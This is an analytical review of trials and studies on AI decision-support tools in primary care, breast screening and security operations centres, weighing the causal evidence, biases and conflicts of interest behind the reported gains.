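Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reviews a clinician's decisions during the visit. It runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds, and the clinician can ignore the signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without access to the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

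AI Consult reduced unresolved red warnings only after Penda helped clinicians use it. Early on, over a third of visits by clinicians with the tool ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same share as in the group that could not see the warnings. Penda then coached the clinicians with the tool, appointed colleagues to promote it and gave individual feedback on how they responded. The share fell to about 20% in their visits, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group.

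This is some of the best evidence that support for users affects what a tool achieves, because the model was available throughout while clinicians' response to it changed. It is not conclusive, because Penda had no uncoached group for comparison and clinicians might have got used to the warnings without coaching. Raters also worked from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to document more, so some of the apparent improvement in care could reflect better notes. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study.

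Patients' reports of feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups. Penda and the health non-profit PATH planned a randomised trial to measure patient outcomes. These matter more than the error rates because many minor illnesses get better even after a mistaken prescription.

### Mammography with AI built into the reading

Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI as part of routine breast screening from the start. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. The time saved therefore did not depend on whether radiologists chose to open the tool.

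The trial randomised more than 105,000 women. Hernström and colleagues reported the main screening results in 2025, and *The Lancet* published the final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, in 2026.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
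| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers are a better test, since they include cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and it did show this.

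In one experiment on over-reliance, breast-screening readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. Radiologists in MASAI may well have made some similar errors, but the gains from the whole arrangement outweighed them. It is uncertain how well MASAI's result applies to countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because much of the saving came from dropping the second reader. The trial has not shown an effect on deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years of follow-up.

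### Speed and accuracy in security exercises

Microsoft has run randomised trials of Security Copilot, its language model assistant for security teams. In one trial in late 2023, novices with the assistant were 44% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. In a second trial, published in early 2024, experienced professionals with the assistant were 7% more accurate and 22% faster. Random assignment makes it likely that the assistant caused these differences. But the participants worked on prepared tasks with models that are now old, and Microsoft sells the product.

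In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu also studied working SOCs and found that the average time to resolve an incident was about 30% lower after organisations adopted Security Copilot. The study did not randomly assign organisations to adopt it, so some may have done so while also hiring staff or improving their procedures. A SOC can also resolve incidents faster by investigating them less thoroughly.

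The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, randomly assigned 148 security professionals to investigate two cloud security alerts either with an AI agent from Dropzone AI or by hand. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* reports these results.

| | With the agent | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Time, first scenario | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Time, second scenario | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |
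| Accuracy, first scenario | 97% | 68% |
| Accuracy, second scenario | 85% | 63% |
| Fall in completeness between scenarios | 16% | 29% |

The differences are large, and random assignment is a strength. However, Dropzone AI commissioned the study, and one of the company's product marketing managers wrote this account. Two scenarios cannot represent a SOC's usual alerts, most of which are harmless. A single accuracy figure also does not show whether analysts missed attacks or raised false alarms. The second scenario was a different task, which could also explain the fall in completeness that Dropzone AI attributes to fatigue.

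The company also reports that 94% of participants viewed AI more positively after using the agent. The opinion percentages it gives, such as 94%, 88%, 82% and 53%, all match whole numbers out of 17, so they may come from far fewer people than the 148 in the title. Enthusiasm after a first session is also weak evidence of calibrated trust, because the users have had little chance to see the agent fail.

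### Time saved at the university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied the companion built inside a university SOC during real work, but without a proper comparison. They estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time they spent on each ticket. The SOC did not record when analysts started tickets by hand, so the researchers relied on three analysts' own estimates.

| Analyst | Tickets with the companion | Median time with it | Own estimate by hand |
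|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

A3's median is about half the usual estimate. A2's saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to half. A5's figures show no clear saving. The claim that this analyst saved at least 30% is based on a remark that the companion saved ten minutes per ticket.

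The companion's timer kept running when an analyst took a break or dealt with another alert, so the actual working time was shorter than the table suggests. But analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked the quicker ones. People are also poor at estimating how long routine work takes them. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, not a vendor, funded the study, but the researchers were measuring a tool they had built.

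A2 described using the saved time for "going more in depth on the ticket". If that is typical, the benefit might be more in the quality of investigations, which nobody measured, than in their speed.

### Which links have causal evidence

| Link | Hospitals | Security operations centres |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output causes wrong decisions | Randomised, in written cases | Randomised, in a phishing exercise |
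| A tool changes what staff do | Randomised, with real patients | Randomised in exercises; observed in live work |
| A tool saves time | Randomised for mammography | Randomised in exercises; estimates and observation in live work |
| A tool prevents harm | Mixed for sepsis; not yet known for breast cancer deaths | Not measured |
| Better fit or support improves results | Mostly correlation, with Penda's coaching the best case | One SOC, before and after screenshots |
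| Greater trust improves results | Interviews and correlation | Interviews and correlation |

Hospitals have much stronger evidence than cybersecurity teams. They have tested tools on real patients, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and have looked for harms as well as benefits. Their evidence is strongest on how tools change the speed of treatment and what staff find, and weaker on whether patients end up better off. Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* that sepsis models have yet to show a consistent benefit to patients.

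The evidence on trust is weak in both sectors. Researchers cannot assign people to trust a tool, but they can randomise things that might affect trust, such as training or a record of the tool's past errors, and then measure decisions. More trust would not always help. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who accepted the planted errors would have done better if they had trusted the tool less.

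Among the security trials, only Bono's phishing experiment directly measured missed attacks. Analysts missed more malicious emails when an agent had wrongly labeled them harmless, but this does not show whether a SOC would miss more or fewer attacks with an agent that had a realistic error rate.

Breaches are also too rare for an ordinary trial. If one organisation in 50 had a serious breach each year, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to reliably detect that a tool had halved the rate. Staged attacks would be a more practical test. SOCs already hire testers to break into their networks. Several SOCs could give the AI tool to randomly chosen shifts, then count how many intrusions each shift caught and how long the testers went unnoticed.
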